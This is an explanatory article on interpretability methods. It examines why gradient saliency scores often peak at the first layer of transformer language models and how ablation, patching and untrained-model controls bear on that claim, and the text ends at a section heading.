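# Gradient saliency and the claim that the first layer dominates in transformer language models

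## What gradients and ablation measure in a transformer

Gradient saliency is a family of methods that score the parts of a neural network by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part. The scores take little compute, because the backward pass used in training also gives the derivative at every layer. Researchers first used these methods to explain image classifiers and later applied them to language models. In language models, layer-by-layer scores often peak in the first layers, and some people take that peak as evidence that the first layer, "layer 0", drives the output. "Layer-zero dominance" is a convenient description of this claim, not an established term. The usual check on a gradient score is ablation, which means switching a part off and measuring how much worse the model does. Because ablation measures the effect of removing a part rather than changing it slightly,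 the meaning of the claim about layer 0 depends on which method is used to support it.

### Blocks, the residual stream and two ways of counting

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a running sum. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the stream:

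$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell, \qquad u_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after block $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention output, $m_\ell$ is the MLP output, and $u_\ell$ is everything the block adds. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final position's vector into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

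Modern models also normalise the stream before each part uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, only divides by the root mean square. Either way, the result depends only on the vector's direction, not its length.

The final vector is therefore the embedding plus one contribution from every block, with no extra weight on layer 0. Layer 0 differs in its position, since every later block computes on a stream that already contains its output.

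Papers differ on which layer is number 0. Ferrando and colleagues give that number to the embedding and call the first block 1. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, also use "0-th layer" for the embeddings. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, numbers the blocks of a four-layer model 0 to 3. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, use both numberings. In their proofs, they treat $f_0$ as a block and, a few lines later, call its output "the embedding contribution". The numbering matters because a model with no embedding has no input, so a finding that "layer 0" is indispensable would be trivial if it meant the embedding but interesting if it meant the first block. Below, layer 0 is the first block, attention plus MLP.

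### Scores built from gradients

Every gradient score requires a single number $f$ to differentiate, such as the logit of the predicted token, its probability, or the loss. Ferrando and colleagues recommend considering the difference between two logits, because a single logit mixes several reasons for a prediction. For example, anything that makes a place name likely after "Paris is in" raises the logit of "France". Subtracting the logit of "Italy" isolates the choice of country.

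**Norm of the gradient with respect to an activation.** This is the plainest score:

$$S_\ell = \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_\ell} \right\|$$

A tiny change $\delta$ to the stream moves $f$ by about $\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_\ell}\cdot\delta$. Among all changes of length $\varepsilon$, the largest effect is $\varepsilon S_\ell$. The score therefore measures the worst case, a small change in the direction that most affects the output, and the model may never produce a change in that direction. The score also depends on the scale of the residual stream. The stream's length differs from layer to layer, so a change of length 1 can be large relative to the vector at one layer and negligible at another.

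**Gradient times activation.** Multiplying the derivative by the activation's own value brings the score closer to a statement about contribution. For a block's output it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_\ell}\cdot u_\ell \;\approx\; f(h_\ell) - f(h_\ell - u_\ell)$$

The left-hand side is a linear estimate of the right-hand side, which is the effect of deleting what the block added. Hou and Castanon apply a version of this score to the whole block output $h_\ell$. They multiply each feature by its derivative, sum over the features at each position, and set negative totals to zero.

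The estimate goes wrong where the function bends. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 takes the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times activation. The opposite error occurs too. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call it overshoot. Take $g(y) = \max(y-1, 0)$ at $y = 1.1$: the output is 0.1, the gradient is 1, and the score is 1.1, eleven times the true effect of setting $y$ to zero. (Their own printed example puts the input just below the threshold, where the gradient is in fact zero; it has to sit just above.)

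Because of normalisation, gradient times activation can give a score of zero to a vector the model needs to make any prediction. Ignoring a tiny stabilising constant in the normalisation step, doubling the final residual vector leaves the logits unchanged, so their derivative along that vector is zero. Gradient times activation, summed over the vector's entries, equals this derivative. Scoring what each block adds to the residual stream, instead of the whole stream, mostly avoids this problem.

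The linear estimate can work well for small components. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated single filters in an image classifier, ten per image on 100 ImageNet images, and found a correlation of 0.92 between gradient times activation and the measured drop in the predicted label's score. They discount this result because ablating filters one at a time is already close to taking a discrete gradient. Each filter is also one of 5,484 in that network, so removing it is a much smaller change than removing a whole transformer block.

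**Norm of the gradient with respect to weights.** Here the derivative is taken against the parameters instead of the running vectors. For component $i$ with weights $W_i$ and $N_i$ parameters, Ye averages over $B$ batches of data:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}} \left\| \nabla_{W_i} \mathcal{L}_b \right\|_F$$

$\mathcal{L}_b$ is the loss on batch $b$, and the subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_i}$ keeps a large MLP matrix from getting a higher score than a small attention matrix just because of its size. Abbes and colleagues average the norm over inputs and omit this division, but the omission matters less when comparing whole blocks of equal size.

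This score measures how quickly the loss would change if training nudged these weights. As Ye puts it, gradient magnitude reflects sensitivity to parameter changes "rather than direct output contribution". The arithmetic of a single weight matrix makes the difference visible. If $y = Wx$ at one position, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}, \qquad \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right\|_F = \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\right\|\,\|x\|$$

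A matrix can score high because the loss is sensitive to its output or merely because its input is large. The product does not include the matrix's contribution, $Wx$.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues designed this method to cure the flat-region problem. Instead of one gradient at the input $x$, it averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which for text may be a set of all-zero embedding vectors:

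$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is correct. More generally, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. The method therefore divides the difference between this output and the baseline's output among the inputs. Both the baseline and the straight path are choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that each proof of the method's uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

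**Layer conductance.** Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to hidden units by means of the chain rule. The conductance of a unit $y$ is the share of the attribution that flows through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Conductance cannot rank whole layers, because it gives every layer the same total. By completeness, the conductances of all units in any one hidden layer sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This result requires that the network split at that layer into two functions applied in sequence, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) writes as $F(x) = G(H(x))$. In a transformer, the residual stream across all positions is such a split. A block's added output $u_\ell$ is not, because the rest of the stream bypasses the block, so the totals for added outputs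 can differ between blocks. A peak in a plot of conductance by depth therefore means that the plot either scores these added outputs or sums absolute values, which counts positive and negative flows that would otherwise cancel.

**Attention weight times its gradient.** An attention head assigns each earlier position a weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, multiply each weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to it:

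$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell}\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

$A_{h,\ell}$ is the weight matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Wang and colleagues interpret the entry $I_\ell(i,j)$ as the significance of the information flow from word $j$ to word $i$. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) applies the formula unchanged to a fine-tuned language model that rates the safety of scenes. Strictly, the entry is a linear estimate of how the loss would change if the link between those two positions were removed. It leaves out the MLPs and treats each attention weight as if it could change independently, although the softmax forces a head's weights at each position to add up to one.

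### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else, runs the rest of the model forward, and records the change. No linear approximation is involved. The definitions in Ferrando and colleagues differ only in the replacement value $\tilde h$:

- zero ablation uses $\tilde h = 0$;
- mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs;
- resample ablation uses its output on one other input.

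In a residual network, zero-ablating a block removes $u_\ell$ and passes $h_{\ell-1}$ through unchanged. The three replacements correspond to three counterfactuals: the block added nothing, it added its average output, or it processed a different text. A block that adds nearly the same vector to every input will appear important under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. The replacement can also give later layers activations unlike those seen in training, in which case part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

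Activation patching is the same operation with a deliberately chosen source. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". They take an MLP's output from the Paris run and insert it at the same place in the Rome run. In their picture the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France". The measured effect is

$$\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde h))\big)$$

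where $f^c$ is the output of component $c$ and "do" marks the forced replacement. Researchers can run this in either direction. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the model needed the clean value, and putting a clean value into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer.

Patching has a limitation similar to conductance's. If an experimenter copies the entire residual stream, at all positions, from the Paris run into the Rome run at any depth, all later computation matches the Paris run, and the answer is necessarily "France". Patching can therefore distinguish between layers only when it replaces part of the stream.

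Abbes and colleagues have a neat way of putting the contrast between gradients and ablation: the gradient is a "tangent" and ablation a "finite-difference jump". They expand the loss increase from deleting a layer's weights $\theta_\ell$:

$$I_a(\ell) \approx -g_\ell^{\top}\theta_\ell + \tfrac12\,\theta_\ell^{\top}H_{\ell\ell}\,\theta_\ell + R$$

with $g_\ell$ the gradient, $H_{\ell\ell}$ the matrix of second derivatives, and $R$ the higher-order terms, which are not small because the weights are not small. A weight-gradient norm keeps only the length of $g_\ell$. It discards the angle between $g_\ell$ and $\theta_\ell$, which alone can make the first term vanish, and it contains nothing about curvature. Some agreement survives all the same. Across the transformers they tested, layer rankings by gradient and by ablation had an average rank correlation of +0.47, which is too high for the scores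 to be unrelated and too low for one to stand in for the other.

### Three readings of "layer 0 dominates"

A sentence like "layer 0 matters most" can mean at least three things.

1. Sensitivity: the output responds more to a small change at layer 0 than to an equal change anywhere else.
2. Necessity: the model fails without layer 0, and fails worse than without any other layer.
3. Specificity: the model computes the behaviour in question at layer 0, and does not compute unrelated behaviour there.

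Gradient norms indicate how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in a layer, while ablation helps show whether a behaviour depends on that layer. Showing that a layer is specific to one behaviour requires comparing different behaviours, which a single gradient or ablation profile doesn't do.

Layer 0 can pass tests of both sensitivity and necessity without storing the fact being predicted. For "Paris is in", the gradient of the "France" logit may be largest at layer 0, and bypassing layer 0 may ruin the prediction. The first result is likely on architectural grounds that have little to do with Paris. If layer 0 does general work on incoming tokens for every later block, both results will also hold for "A report about the Impressionists", where the next word should be "has" and not "have". Geography and verb agreement have nothing in common except that the model has to process the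 words first, so the tests would be detecting that shared processing, and the fact about Paris may be stored many layers later.

Patching doesn't by itself justify the inference. Inserting layer 0's output for "Paris" into the Rome run may well shift the answer towards "France", since that output depends heavily on the city name in the prompt. Changing the word in the prompt would have the same effect. An intervention that changes the country but not the choice between "has" and "have" would be evidence for a localisation claim, meaning a claim that a behaviour is computed in a named part of a model.

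*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports this pattern in a small four-layer model, based on zeroing each of the 16 attention heads in turn at three stages of training. Before the transition that the paper studies, removing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. Afterwards, removing any one head in layer 0 raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, equivalent to dividing the probability of the right answer by 22 to 40. The paper's explanation is that these heads take in the input tokens, which makes them necessary for whatever the model does next. It also cautions that zeroing a head gives later layers unfamiliar inputs.

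Larger models show the same pattern. Abbes and colleagues define a layer's Necessity as the rise in loss when they bypass it, and report that in transformers layer 0 alone accounts for about 62% of the total over all layers. They also compared profiles across tasks ranging from code generation to commonsense questions. For Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, two small open models, the least similar pair of ablation profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.999 and 1.000 respectively, where 1 means identical shape. A single huge spike at layer 0 is enough to produce similarities this high, and it appears whatever the task. Llama-3.2-1B varied more, with a lowest similarity of 0.800. The gradient profiles also varied little between tasks, with similarities of 0.959 to 0.989, but Abbes and colleagues describe them as nearly flat, so their similarity comes from the lack of any strong peak.

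### Saliency over tokens and saliency over layers

Most published tests of gradient saliency check whether a method finds the right words in a prompt or the right pixels in an image. They don't test the layer profile.

Input saliency and layer profiles are easy to confuse because both are computed from the same derivatives. These gradient scores can be arranged in a grid with one row per layer and one column per token position. Input saliency is the bottom row, at the embeddings, and measures how sensitive the prediction was to each token. A layer profile reduces each row to one number and compares the rows. Columns correspond neatly to words only in the bottom row. Hou and Castanon explain that after one block of the encoder models they study, attention has made the vector at each position a function of the entire input, so a high score at the third position in layer 5 no longer measures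 sensitivity to the third word alone. (In a decoder-only model, that vector is a function of the third word and everything before it.) They translate the upper layers' scores back into tokens with the model's own language-modelling head, so their method produces a ranking of words, despite the phrase "layer saliency" in their title.

Comparisons along a row are also safer than comparisons between rows. Every cell in the embedding row refers to the same kind of vector at the same stage of processing. Between rows, the length of the residual stream vector and the amount of network still to come change, and both affect the gradient whether or not the layer does anything important. A method could therefore pick out the right words every time and still rank the layers badly. The axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues don't help rank layers, since they govern how credit is divided among inputs,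 and their extension to hidden layers gives every full layer the same total.

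## Why the first layers often receive the largest gradients

A small change to the first layer's output passes through every later layer before it reaches the prediction, and each of those layers can enlarge it. A change to the last layer's output doesn't pass through any of them. The first layer can therefore have the largest gradient even in a network whose layers all do the same thing.

### Three identical blocks

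As a simple example, suppose a residual network carries one number instead of a vector. It has three blocks and no normalisation, and each block adds half of its input to that input. An input of 1 becomes 1.5 after block 0, 2.25 after block 1 and 3.375 after block 2.

Suppose a model has three blocks, and blocks 1 and 2 each multiply any small change in their input by 1.5. A change in block 0's output passes through both, so the gradient with respect to block 0's output is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A change in block 1's output passes only through block 2, so its gradient is 1.5. The gradient for block 2's output is 1 because no block follows it.

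| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the block adds | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Gradient with respect to that amount | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times that amount | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Gradient with respect to the block's weight | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Fall in the output when the block is removed | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Of these measures, only the plain gradient with respect to a block's output is largest for block 0. Each unit block 0 adds changes the final output more, but block 0 adds fewer units, so the gradient times the block's output is the same for every block. The weight gradients are also equal. Each block's weight is the 0.5 by which it multiplies its input, and the weight gradient is the output gradient times that input, which grows from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. Removing any one block also has the same effect, since the remaining two each multiply by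 1.5 and give an output of 2.25.

The pattern reverses if each block instead subtracts half of what it receives. The output is then 0.125 and the gradients are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the last block seems to dominate. Yet removing any one block still raises the output by the same amount, from 0.125 to 0.25. In both networks, whether a layer stands out depends only on which score is used.

### The product of Jacobians

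In a transformer, the factor of 1.5 becomes a matrix. A block's Jacobian records how much each coordinate of the stream after the block changes per unit change in each coordinate before it. Since a block adds its output to the stream, its Jacobian is the identity matrix $I$, for the stream that passes straight through, plus the derivative of what the block adds. With $L$ blocks numbered 0 to $L-1$, the gradient at layer $\ell$ is

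$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_\ell} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{L-1}}\,(I+B_{L-1})\cdots(I+B_{\ell+1}), \qquad B_k = \frac{\partial u_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

The gradient at layer 0's output contains $L-1$ of these Jacobian factors, and the gradient at the last layer's output contains none. The gradient at the embedding also includes layer 0's own Jacobian, so a "layer 0" score includes the first block's amplification only if "layer 0" refers to the embedding rather than the first block's output.

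Multiplying out the brackets gives the identity, plus each $B_k$, plus every product of two or more of them. For block 0 of the scalar network, that is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) warns that the other terms may cancel part of the identity, so the identity does not guarantee that the gradient won't vanish. In the subtracting network, for example, the sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25.

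Whether the gradient grows on its way back through a block depends on the block's derivative. If $g$ is the gradient arriving from above, then

$$\|g(I+B)\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + 2\,g\cdot(gB) + \|gB\|^2$$

The last term is never negative. The gradient shrinks only if the middle term is negative enough to outweigh it, which happens when the block tends to undo changes in the direction that matters for the output. If $B$ has no particular relation to $g$, the middle term is close to zero and the gradient grows. Gradients should therefore grow towards the input when blocks add something unrelated to what is already there.

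### How normalisation and the length of the stream shape the profile

Normalisation, which the scalar network lacks, affects the gradients considerably. Most recent language models are pre-norm, meaning each block normalises a copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Since a block's output depends only on the stream's direction, a change of a given size affects that output less when the stream vector is longer.

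Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove a bound for RMSNorm that makes this precise:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{rms}}(x)\| \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learned gain, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries, and the left-hand side is the largest factor by which the normalisation step can stretch a small change. Every $B_k$ contains this Jacobian. If the stream's norm is ten times larger when it enters a block, the bound on the normalisation step's contribution to the block's derivative is ten times smaller.

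The residual stream vector gets longer with depth. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* that the sum of $L$ independent vectors of length 1 has an expected squared length of $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. The stream grows faster when blocks add vectors that point the same way as the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes roughly linear growth early in training to this alignment, and reports streams up to 120 times longer in standard models than in a design built to avoid the growth.

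Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. Its length grew rapidly, while what the attention and MLP parts add grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the layers' contributions stayed fairly constant through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Training could offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages this. In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, they found that the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

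A rough calculation shows what growth of this kind does to gradients. Suppose the embedding and each of 32 blocks' outputs are unrelated vectors of length 1. Suppose also that each block turns a small change in its normalised input into an equally large change in its output, in an unrelated direction. The stream entering block $k$ then has squared length $k+1$, and on average the block multiplies the squared gradient by $1 + \frac{1}{k+1}$. The product telescopes:

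$$\|g_\ell\|^2 = \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{31}\frac{k+2}{k+1}\,\|g_{31}\|^2 = \frac{33}{\ell+2}\,\|g_{31}\|^2$$

The gradient is about 1.4 times as large at layer 15 as at the last layer, and about 4.1 times as large at layer 0. Most of the rise comes in the first few layers. People interpret this pattern as dominance, but these 32 blocks are statistically identical. If the stream had stayed at length 1 while every block kept its full effect, the ratio at layer 0 would have been about 46,000. The lengthening of the stream greatly reduces the gradient's growth and concentrates the remaining growth near the input.

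In this example, the stream after layer $\ell$ has squared length $\ell+2$, so the gradient norm times the stream's length is the same at every layer. A score that measured the effect of changing the stream by a fixed proportion of its length, such as 1%, would therefore have no peak. The product is also constant in the scalar network, where 2.25 × 1.5, 1.5 × 2.25 and 1 × 3.375 all equal 3.375.

Theoretical work agrees on the direction of the effect, although real blocks are neither random nor identical. In the analysis in *SpanNorm* (2026), the variance of a pre-norm stream grows in proportion to depth, so the Jacobians of deep blocks approach the identity and gradients pass through them almost unchanged. *GPAS* (2025) gives an upper bound on the gradient from the last layer back to the first, and this bound rises linearly with the number of layers. The growth in variance also depends on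 the model's design. In 1.3-billion-parameter models, *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports a final variance 14 times that of a method that deliberately suppresses the growth. Differences in raw gradient norms between such models would mostly reflect the lengths of their stream vectors.

In the scalar network's weight gradients, the growing inputs exactly offset the shrinking output gradients. In a pre-norm model, normalisation keeps the inputs to each block at about the same length, so the inputs no longer offset this shrinkage and the weight gradients also shrink with depth. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) recorded gradients for the second MLP weight matrix in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters at the start of training. Early layers received much larger gradients than late ones.

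Shleifer and colleagues found the opposite slope, with the largest gradients at the last layers, in a post-norm model. This is the original transformer design, which normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the normalisation Jacobian multiplies everything that passes through the layer, including the direct route. *KiteNorm* (2026) bounds the factor by which this Jacobian can stretch a gradient at the learned gain divided by the standard deviation of the vector, so a large enough standard deviation shrinks the gradient at every layer. *SpanNorm* gives the example of a standard deviation of 1.05, which compounds over 128 layers to shrink the gradient about 500-fold. Moving one normalisation step was enough to move the peak from one end of the network to the other. If the gradient profile showed which layer matters most, it would be the first layer in a pre-norm model and the last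 in a post-norm model.

Trained models need not show the slope at all, as the nearly flat profiles of Abbes and colleagues show.

### Gradient sinks at the first token

When a layer profile combines the gradients at all token positions, the first position can outweigh all the others. In most language models, many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. The same position often has massive activations, meaning that a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest.

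Chen and colleagues show how an attention sink concentrates gradients. In the forward pass, an attention head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_s$ from earlier positions, with weights $a_{ts}$. The backward pass uses the same weights in the other direction:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at position $t$. If 1,000 later positions each give half their attention to the first token, and their gradients share a common component, the first token's value vector receives 500 times that component.

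The concentration of gradient at the first token was measured in models trained for the study, from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. At the normalised input to attention, the median ratio of the first token's gradient norm to the average over the next 31 positions was typically between 10 and 100. The excess gradient came through the key vectors and especially the value vectors. The query gradient at the first token is exactly zero, because that token can attend only to itself.

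They summed gradients over a batch of 512 sequences before taking norms, which favours gradients that point the same way in every text. A saliency score on a single prompt could have a different ratio. In their 0.3-billion-parameter model, the median ratio was 40.3. If the 31 comparison positions had equal gradient norms, the first token would account for about 98% of the sum of squared norms over all 32 positions. A layer profile built on such sums would mostly reflect one token, which often carries little information about the text.

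Massive activations work against this concentration. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that the residual stream's magnitude has almost no effect in the forward pass but matters in the backward pass, because normalisation removes the vector's length before a block uses it and divides the returning gradient by that length. Chen and colleagues found that, at the first token, the attention branch amplified the gradient enormously, and the normalisation step then compressed it about as strongly because the vector was very long. Across most blocks, the residual-stream gradient therefore changed by a factor close to 1. Saliency scores for the first token could differ widely within the same layer of the same model, depending on whether they are measured at the normalised input or in the residual stream.

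One experiment tested whether gradient pressure causes the massive activations by training models with an extra step, called V-scale, which shrinks small value vectors and weakens the gradients passing back through them. The first token's value vectors are usually small, so V-scale affects it most. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, the median ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained. A control that altered only the backward pass also shrank the activations, which is fairly strong evidence that the gradients alone can produce the effect. The experiments cover only dense models similar to Llama. It therefore makes sense to report layer profiles with and without the first position.

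### Jacobians measured in production-scale models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In Llama, the size of the block's own derivative $B$ relative to the full Jacobian $I+B$, measured as $\|B\|_F / \|I+B\|_F$, fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. If $B$ on average neither reinforces nor opposes the identity, a small change in a random direction grows about 3.7-fold in the early block with the highest ratio and about 1.2-fold in the late block with the lowest. This estimate is rough, especially for the middle layers, where most eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, but it matches the expectation that most of the amplification happens in the early blocks.

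Eigenvalues turn out to be a poor guide to amplification. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, which suggests shrinking, yet it sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5). Matrices with this kind of hidden stretch are called non-normal, and Llama's early blocks are strongly non-normal. When Fernando and Guitchounts restored this part of the Jacobians step by step, holding the eigenvalues fixed, the size of the product over all layers rose by several orders of magnitude.

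The product over all 32 Llama blocks also has few effective directions. By an entropy-based count, about 7 of the 4,096 directions at the embedding still appreciably affect the final stream, compared with about 436 for the last block alone. The final stream is therefore highly sensitive to changes at the bottom of the network along a few directions and insensitive along nearly all the others, so the worst case that a gradient norm measures may be far from typical.

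These measurements do not give a layer profile. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each token's vector through a block by itself, so their Jacobians leave out attention between positions, which creates gradient sinks. They also measured effects on the final stream rather than on a particular logit.

An experimenter could check sensitivity directly by nudging the stream and running the model forward, but the result depends on the size of the nudge. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) tracked nudges of two sizes through a language model. At a size of 0.1, nudges grew more in the directions that were sensitive according to the Jacobian. At $10^{-10}$, they grew about equally in all directions because rounding errors dominated.

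### The untrained copy as a control

To check whether architecture can produce the peak at the first layer, one can compute the same profile in an untrained copy of the model. The copy needs the same configuration, with weights drawn afresh from the original initialisation. The texts, the score, the token positions and the way of combining them should stay the same. Repeating this with several random seeds shows how much the profile varies by chance. An untrained model's predictions are close to uniform, which gives its gradients a different overall scale, so the comparison should use the profiles' shapes, for example each layer's share of the total.

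OLMo's developers released the model's starting checkpoint, and it shows why the control is worth running. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how far the directions a block responds to most strongly overlap with the directions it writes to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix such as the identity and about 0.016 for random directions. In the untrained model it averaged 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones, and at layer 0 it was 0.016. Layer 0 was already the odd one out before the model had seen any text. Freshly initialised embeddings are usually short vectors, which would make the first normalisation step very sensitive, and that is probably the reason. After training, layer 0 no longer had the lowest overlap. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend a randomly initialised baseline for studies of activation graphs, and the reasoning carries over to layer profiles. For models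 as small as the four-layer ones in which Ye measured gradient norms, the extra cost is negligible. (Similar randomisation tests exist for saliency maps over inputs.)

An untrained model's gradient profile does not always have a peak. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) measured expected weight gradients at initialisation in models with six encoder and six decoder layers. The gradients were almost equal across layers in the pre-norm model but grew with depth in the post-norm model. Shleifer and colleagues found a clear slope in a deeper pre-norm model at the beginning of training. The studies differ in depth, task and type of norm, so they don't show how soon the slope appears. A developer with early checkpoints can find out by computing the profile at each one.

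If the untrained copy has the same peak as the trained model, the peak isn't evidence about anything the model learned. A peak found only in the trained model is harder to interpret. Training produced it, but training also increases the norm of the residual stream and creates massive activations, and both alter gradients without making layer 0 more important to the computation. A stricter control would keep the size of each trained weight matrix and scramble its contents. Fernando and Guitchounts did something comparable with Llama's Jacobians, replacing the non-normal part of each with random numbers of the same total size. The number of effective directions rose from about 7 to 216, so the narrowing in Llama comes from learned structure, not just the size of the numbers. The untrained copy alone couldn't have shown this, because its numbers also differ in size.

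## What layer-by-layer saliency has found in language models

Studies that score trained language models layer by layer differ on which layers matter most, but they rarely rank layer 0 first. They also measure different things. Some compare words or positions within a layer, one uses gradients as input to a classifier for wrong answers, and one searches for the best single layer to train.

### Two studies from 2023

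A prompt can show a model two film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a third review with no label. A capable model will often supply the missing label without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used their attention-times-gradient score to trace how information flows through such prompts, and concluded that the label words act as anchors. On their account, information from the examples collects at the label words in shallow layers, and the model extracts it from there in deep layers to make its prediction.

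In this account, both ends of the network matter, and neither is ranked above the other. If it is right, losing either stage should ruin the prediction. Some of the sequence would hold in any transformer, because a label word can't pass on information about a review before attention has brought that information in. But the architecture doesn't determine whether label words or other tokens, such as full stops, gather the information, or at what depth gathering gives way to reading out, so those parts of the claim need evidence. Because "shallow" covers a range of layers and the score leaves out the MLPs, the result can't show how much layer 0 as a whole contributes.

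Later work still gives label words a central role. Some researchers had proposed that in-context learning creates a task vector, a single vector that conveys the whole task and that experimenters can patch into a prompt without demonstrations. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues dispute that such a global vector always exists and treat the label words as local task vectors instead.

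Hou and Castanon, also in 2023, wanted to know which layer's saliency map picks out the most meaningful words. Their model was RoBERTa-base, a 12-block encoder, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset) and news articles by topic (AG News). To test a map, they masked the whole text, revealed the highest-scoring words first, and tracked how quickly the classifier's accuracy recovered. A second test hid words and looked for a steep fall in accuracy. (Their description has the least important words disappearing first, but a steep fall only counts as success if the most important ones do.)

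Middle layers did best. The area under the accuracy curve in the revealing test was:

| Map | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.829 |
| Embeddings (their layer 0) | 0.797 | 0.853 |
| Best layer | 0.867 (layer 7) | 0.895 (layer 6) |

The best-performing layers were 5 to 8 on SST-2 and 6, 8 and 9 on AG News. Layer 1, the first block, was not among the best for either dataset.

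The middle-layer maps also had fewer words that counted as important for more than one class. This is an advantage, because a word that scores highly for both positive and negative reviews doesn't explain much. But some of the improvement over the embedding map may come from a difference in method. The embedding map was plain gradient times activation, while the deeper maps needed an extra step to translate the scores back into words.

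Hou and Castanon conclude from their comparison of saliency maps that information in the later layers is "more important for model classification performance". Their tests mask words, and every remaining word still passes through all 12 blocks, so finding that one map is better doesn't show which layers matter.

### Conductance by position

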